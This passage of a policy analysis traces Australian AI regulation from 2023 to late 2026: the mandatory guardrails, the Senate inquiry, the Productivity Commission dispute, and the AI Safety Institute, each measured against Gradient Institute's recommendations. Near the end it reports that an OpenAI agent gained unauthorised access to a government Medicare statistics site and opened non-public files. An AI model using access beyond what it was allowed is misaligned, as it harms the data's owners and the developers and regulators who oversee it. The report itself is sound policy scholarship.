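The paper moved furthest towards Gradient's position on general-purpose models. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, the advocacy group Good Ancestors said the paper showed "a substantial increase in maturity" over the 2023 discussion paper because it acknowledged that people could turn AI into a weapon and that humans could lose control of it. The department proposed covering all general-purpose models on the grounds that nobody can foresee their risks, which was also the core of Gradient's argument about frontier models.

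Gradient wanted developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it, whereas the guardrails mostly governed how developers work. Certification would show that the developer had tested the model and managed its risks, but the paper set no level of danger at which the developer would have to withhold it. The guardrails were therefore easier to comply with than Gradient's "no danger" standard, but gave weaker protection against the catastrophes that worried Gradient most.

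The guardrails were broader than Gradient's proposal in another respect, because they would have covered every general-purpose model, including small ones that could not plausibly cause a disaster. Gradient would have applied only some of its standards that widely. Most of the companies concerned were overseas. Australia could set conditions for selling a model to Australians, but it had little power over how a company in California trained one. The international standards Gradient wanted could have filled that gap.

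### The Senate inquiry

The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was holding an inquiry while the department was preparing the guardrails. Gradient made a written submission, number 100 of 245. Simpson-Young gave evidence in Canberra on 20 May 2024, during his term on the Expert Group. He appeared after the Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, who told senators that discrimination law already covered new technology. She wanted the government to adapt existing laws where it could and write specific rules only for the gaps that AI had opened. This was close to Gradient's 2023 position on uses of AI.

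Simpson-Young took two questions on notice, meaning the institute would answer them later in writing. Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* records that the chair, Tony Sheldon, asked about the "decline of Australian AI" and his deputy, David Shoebridge, asked about risk assessment and evaluation. The committee received both answers on 17 June.

The committee published its final report in November 2024, two months after the proposals paper. Its first three recommendations were that the government should:

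- pass a new law on high-risk uses of AI that applied to the whole economy, in line with Option 3;
- define high risk by principles, and add a list of examples that did not claim to be complete;
- include general-purpose models, such as large language models, on that list.

The chapter containing these recommendations does not mention Gradient, even where it cites other submitters who wanted an AI safety institute or similar oversight body. The Senate report's appendices list Gradient's submission, appearance and written answers.

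### The committee's case for an AI Act

The committee thought the threats from high-risk AI were too broad for Option 1, which would add guardrails to existing laws one at a time. This would produce separate and inconsistent rules, and some rights would "fall through the cracks" while Parliament worked on others. Parliament would also have to keep revising many laws as the technology changed. A single Act would avoid these problems and would fit better with the approaches of the European Union, Canada, Britain and the United States. The committee admitted that an Act might duplicate existing rules, but believed the benefits were greater.

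The argument about gaps is the strongest of these. Gradient's alternative depended on the government reviewing every relevant law, and the interim response had already identified at least ten legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying. An Act would set minimum requirements while that work went on. The argument from foreign practice has weakened, because in January 2025 Canada's AI bill lapsed and President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI.

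The committee was less fair to those who favoured adapting existing laws. It attributed their case "particularly" to the big technology companies, although its own chapter quotes Finlay, the public broadcaster SBS and the Governance Institute of Australia making versions of it. Gradient also favoured adapting existing laws to cover uses of AI, but it was asking for stricter control of those companies' models.

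The committee agreed with Gradient that companies building general-purpose models needed special rules, but mostly for other reasons. It had questioned Amazon, Google and Meta and found them evasive about their training data. When asked which of 28 listed products had supplied user data for training, Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data and pointed to its privacy policy. Meta would not say whether it had used private messages from WhatsApp. The committee called these models high risk because of secrecy, market power, the use of copyrighted and personal material without consent, and the range of possible applications. It mentioned elsewhere in the chapter that frontier models might help someone design chemical weapons, but that danger had little influence on the recommendation.

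This affects the kind of law that would follow. A duty to disclose would do much to fix secrecy about data, but it is not enough if a model might have a dangerous ability that its developer has not found. In that case, a regulator also needs tests and some power to stop a release. The committee wanted "higher testing, transparency and accountability requirements", but it did not address when a model would be too dangerous to release.

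### The Coalition senators' dissent

Two members from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed about the Act. Their *Dissenting report* called it "a last resort", to be used only for gaps that amending existing laws could not fill. They worried that an Act would burden businesses while Australia's productivity was barely growing, and cited the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute and the technology industry group DIGI in support.

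They also accused the government of "complete inaction" on AI policy. This was an exaggeration, since the government had already appointed the Expert Group, issued the voluntary standard and published the guardrails for consultation. But the guardrails were still only a proposal ten months after ministers had described existing laws as inadequate.

For uses of AI such as the fraud detector, the dissent is close to Gradient's 2023 proposal. Both are weak because a government can promise to look for gaps and then take years to do it.

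The similarity between Gradient's position and that of the dissenting senators, McGrath and Reynolds, does not extend to frontier models. The senators thought a list naming general-purpose models would be redundant, because good principles would already cover anything high risk. Principles work for a system with a known use, because an official can assess who might be hurt and how badly. That assessment is much harder for a frontier model, which is why Gradient had argued for separate rules on development. The senators proposed no alternative to those rules, although they regarded AI as an "unprecedented" risk to Australia's national security.

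## The 2025 dispute with the Productivity Commission and the policy Australia adopted

### The commission's case

Nine months after the dissenting senators called an AI Act a last resort, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, took the same position. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked the commission how to speed up productivity growth, which in the decade to 2020 was the slowest in 60 years. Its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, came out on 5 August 2025, and the first chapter is about AI.

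The commission thought AI would probably raise multifactor productivity, the output a country gets from its labour and capital combined, by more than 2.3% over ten years. That would raise labour productivity by roughly 4.3%, according to Global Government Forum's *Australia urged to set 'rules of the game'* (2025). In its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, dated 10 December 2025, the Productivity Commission estimated that AI would add about $116 billion to GDP over the decade. It called this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Other studies' estimates of the gain in multifactor productivity ranged from 0.5% to 13%, and even the lowest would be worth about $26 billion.

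To protect these gains, the commission made three draft recommendations in August: that the government finish reviewing existing laws for gaps, write AI-specific rules only as a last resort, and pause the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete.

In a gap analysis, an agency that knows a field asks how people there use AI, or soon will, and how much risk this adds. It then asks who can influence the risk and whether existing rules cover it, or could with better guidance or enforcement. If not, the government amends them or writes a technology-neutral rule. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, has already done such a review for those that contain AI. A reviewer looking at the bank whose fraud detector blocks recent migrants too often would find that discrimination law already forbids the unfair treatment, but that nobody has told banks which error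 rates to compare. The government could fix this with guidance, which is much quicker to produce than an Act.

The commission argued that most harms from AI are older problems that AI makes easier to cause or larger in scale, as with deepfakes. It also warned that badly designed regulation is expensive, citing the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. Compared with American firms, European firms cut their data storage by 26% after the law, and technology venture investment fell by 24%. The commission admitted that most of this evidence covers only the short term. The GDPR also applies to almost every business that handles personal data, so it is better evidence of the likely cost of economy-wide guardrails than of rules for a few frontier developers.

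Uncertainty about future rules can also deter investment. The software company MYOB told the commission it wanted to know the guardrails' status and timing, and how they were likely to divide legal responsibility. This is a good reason to make a decision on the guardrails, but not necessarily to pause them, because a pause would have prolonged the uncertainty.

The commission's case for reviewing existing law first was stronger. If Parliament imposes general duties before that review, some will duplicate existing law. The Law Council of Australia supported completing the reviews in *Harnessing data and digital technology*, its response to the interim report. Others thought waiting was the greater risk. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) argues that delaying safeguards could expose people and institutions to significant harm.

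### Gradient's reply

Gradient Institute replied on 15 September with *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025). It argued that the commission's recommendations would be the same if "AI" were replaced with a new form of transport that has fixed capabilities, that scientists understand well, and whose effects people can control through how they use it. Gradient concluded that the commission was treating all AI as conventional technology.

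The test shows only that the commission's approach does not depend on anything distinctive about AI, not that the recommendations are wrong. A principle that works for vehicles and medicines might also work for language models, and governments usually want principles that apply widely. Gradient still had to show that some AI is different in a way that matters to regulators.

Gradient made that argument only for advanced AI, a term it took from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* for the most capable general-purpose systems and their successors. It accepted that the commission's principles could work for older kinds of machine learning, such as credit scoring, and in 2023 it had itself recommended more or less a gap analysis of existing regulation. Gradient and the commission therefore had little reason to disagree about the bank's fraud detector, but they did disagree about whether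 a gap analysis would be enough for advanced AI and whether it was safe to wait while agencies carried one out.

### Whether gap analysis can cope with advanced AI

Gradient said three properties made advanced AI exceptional: its capabilities change unpredictably, people can use it for almost anything, and scientists understand it poorly. These properties expose weaknesses in the commission's version of gap analysis, but the method still has some use.

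Gradient quoted the international report's forecast that progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". It worried that a much more capable model might arrive while officials were still reviewing the law for the previous one. Faster and more frequent reviews would address much of this concern, but Australia's reviews had been slow. Almost two years after the government's interim response of January 2024, the commission was still telling agencies to finish their reviews and start any they had not begun.

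A bigger problem is that these models are general-purpose. The commission wanted agencies to assess risk one use at a time, and would allow AI-specific regulation only for particular uses. Suppose a developer trains a model that can plan a cyberattack, and somebody steals it before release. A review of uses would miss the danger however quickly officials worked, because nobody has used the model yet. But officials could check whether any Australian law governs how companies train and secure such models. That would still be a gap analysis, but it would cover development as well as use.

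The lack of scientific understanding makes every kind of regulation harder. Gradient pointed out that outside regulators will struggle to assess a model's risks if its developers cannot explain its behaviour. The same lack of understanding would make it hard to write good technical standards for frontier models. This is a good reason to fund research, whichever side is right about legislation.

### The commission's answer

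The commission received more than 700 submissions on its interim report. It released the final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, on 19 December (Dawson and Amir, 2026). It kept its recommendations on gap analysis and AI-specific law, and made no exception for advanced AI. It dropped its recommendation to pause the guardrails because the government had already abandoned them. Instead, it named the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of regulation to use only as a last resort.

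The Productivity Commission slightly narrowed the dispute by changing its wording. In its draft, it accepted AI-specific rules only if technology-neutral ones were "not feasible". It later also allowed them where neutral rules "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". It also wanted agencies to work with the new Australian AI Safety Institute on their reviews, which would give the agencies some of the expertise Gradient thought they lacked.

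The commission used the *International AI Safety Report* to classify harms, and its list includes loss of control. It still argued that few of AI's risks were wholly new. This is convincing for fraud and deepfakes, but losing control of an AI system has no obvious earlier counterpart.

### Gradient's change of emphasis

In 2023 Gradient wanted enforceable national standards for frontier models, and wanted developers to prove that their models were safe. In 2025 it wrote that the most urgent step was "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today". It asked for a national body to research advanced AI and keep measuring its capabilities and risks.

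Gradient Institute did not want the government to regulate "prematurely". It thought that investing in scientific knowledge would reduce uncertainty, allow policy based on evidence both before and after harm occurred, and help ensure that the government had powers to intervene quickly where necessary.

Gradient left room for narrower or later rules with the words "not necessarily", "broad" and "today", and it criticised the commission for assuming that a pause was safe. But it did not repeat its calls for enforceable standards, proof of safety or binding international agreements, or say whether it still wanted them. The summary that Gradient Institute (2025) posted ten days later proposed the new body and more adaptive frameworks but did not mention mandatory rules.

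The two positions are compatible, because a regulator needs experts before it can enforce technical standards. But a developer can ignore a research body's findings until someone has the legal power to stop a release.

### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, eight days before the date on the commission's final report. It chose to rely on existing, largely technology-neutral laws, a choice the commission welcomed. ABC News (2026) reported that the government had moved away from a single AI Act, a central AI regulator and an advisory body of experts. The government also dropped the mandatory guardrails, fifteen months after the department had proposed them.

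Work on particular laws continued. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), covers reviews of copyright and of AI regulation in healthcare, enforceable online safety codes, and possible restrictions on apps that make fake nude images. This is close to what both Gradient and the commission had recommended for uses of AI.

The government tabled its March 2026 response to the Senate committee on 1 April. In it, the government compared AI with other general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the kind of comparison Gradient had warned against. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay complained that the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk, but he was glad that it was setting up a safety institute, as he had recommended to the committee in 2024.

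### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the plan, and gave it $29.9 million over four years. ABC News reported that the institute would work on "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and training, and "downstream" harms to people affected by its use. Gradient draws almost the same distinction between development risk and application risk.

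The AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. In its job notice for the institute's head, *General Manager AI Safety Institute*, the department described the institute as neither a regulator nor a statutory body. It therefore cannot order a company to do anything, and ministers could close it without asking Parliament.

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, described the Australian AI Safety Institute's progress in *AI Safety Forum* in July 2026. Kate Conroy was leading it, Paul Salmon was joining to lead research on safety science, and the staff included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Charlton said the institute began testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. Australia had also signed agreements in May to share testing methods and expertise with the British and Canadian institutes.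 The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* adds that Australia has contributed to joint international tests of how AI works in different languages and whether AI agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats.

Charlton also announced that the institute and Gradient were developing a framework for the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. He called AI "a unique technology in our history" and said governments had to respond to frontier risks before the evidence was complete. That view is much closer to Gradient's argument than the comparison with electricity was. The joint framework shows that Gradient was working with the government by then, but not that its submission had changed anyone's mind.

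Critics thought Australia's AI Safety Institute was too small. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) called for more ambition. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, put the British institute's funding at 16 times the Australian one's. It said the British institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could threaten companies' cybersecurity, while Australia had no such opportunity.

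The announcement came ten weeks after Gradient asked for a national scientific body, but many others had asked for something similar. Good Ancestors' submission to the 2024 Senate inquiry was about how Australia could establish a safety institute, according to its *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI*. Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, also urged the government to create one, Medianet reported. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) traced such calls back to 2023. No published document credits the decision to Gradient.

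### The return to mandatory rules in 2026

The policy of relying on existing law lasted about seven months. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a set of national AI standards, with supporting legislation to reach Parliament in early 2027. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the standards were to cover data centres' energy and water use, artists' rights, and the responsible use of AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate them. Five days later the government added a list of consumer priorities, including a duty on AI companies to design their products for safety. In August, Parliament appointed a joint committee to examine AI.

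Frontier models drew more attention after a security breach. On 24 September Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a public Medicare statistics website in June. The agent had opened non-public files, but investigators did not believe it had reached personal information, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September and apologised for both the breach and its slow response.

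The joint committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models that companies train in Australia.

Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reports that the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator on 10 November. It says the planned standards would require frontier companies operating in Australia to keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the AI Safety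 Institute would assess the models independently and that the regulator could penalise companies that refused. Later that month, the joint committee published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

The breach supports Gradient's view that some harm starts with development. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet improperly. This suggests the agent was still in training, in which case a review of how customers use AI would not have covered it. It was also unclear whether anyone had broken the law, and officials suggested a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Yet the breach also shows the risk of leaving reviews unfinished, because a thorough review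 of criminal law might have found that gap earlier. The industry department had pointed out in 2024 that many laws assume a human is acting.

The November plan is the closest the government has come to Gradient's 2023 recommendation for national standards with verification and enforcement, but the government has not said that developers must prove a model safe before releasing it. The government also defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the current cutting edge, whereas Gradient defined it by possible danger to the public. Under the government's definition, a model could stop counting as frontier AI because competitors improved, even if it had not become any safer.

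The government presented the regulator as a response to the breach. Gradient had recommended something similar three years earlier, but the announcement does not link the decision to that advice.

### Recommendations and outcomes

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Year | Gradient's recommendation | Outcome | What Australia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Apply existing laws to AI, guide regulators, and add controls for new risks | Partly adopted | Relied on existing laws and reviewed several, but had not finished all the reviews by December 2025 |
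| 2023 | Create an expert body to help regulators and advise the government | Adopted | Opened the AI Safety Institute in 2026 |
| 2023 | Invest in safety standards and ways of verifying compliance, for use worldwide | Partly adopted | Funded model testing and joined international tests; standards still in preparation |
| 2023 | Lead international coordination on frontier models | Partly adopted | Signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreements with Britain and Canada, none of which binds developers |
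| 2023 | Adopt national standards for frontier models, with verification and enforcement | Not adopted | Announced standards and a regulator in November 2026, with legislation due in early 2027 |
| 2023 | Convene experts to support the work on frontier models | Adopted | Gave this work to the AI Safety Institute |
| 2025 | Acknowledge that advanced AI is exceptional | Partly adopted | Compared AI with electricity in March 2026, but planned separate duties for frontier companies in November |
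| 2025 | Invest immediately and substantially in a national scientific body | Partly adopted | Gave the AI Safety Institute $29.9 million over four years |
| 2025 | Use that body to inform more adaptive regulation and wider policy | Partly adopted | Told the institute to advise regulators and agencies, and planned to use its assessments in enforcing the new standards |
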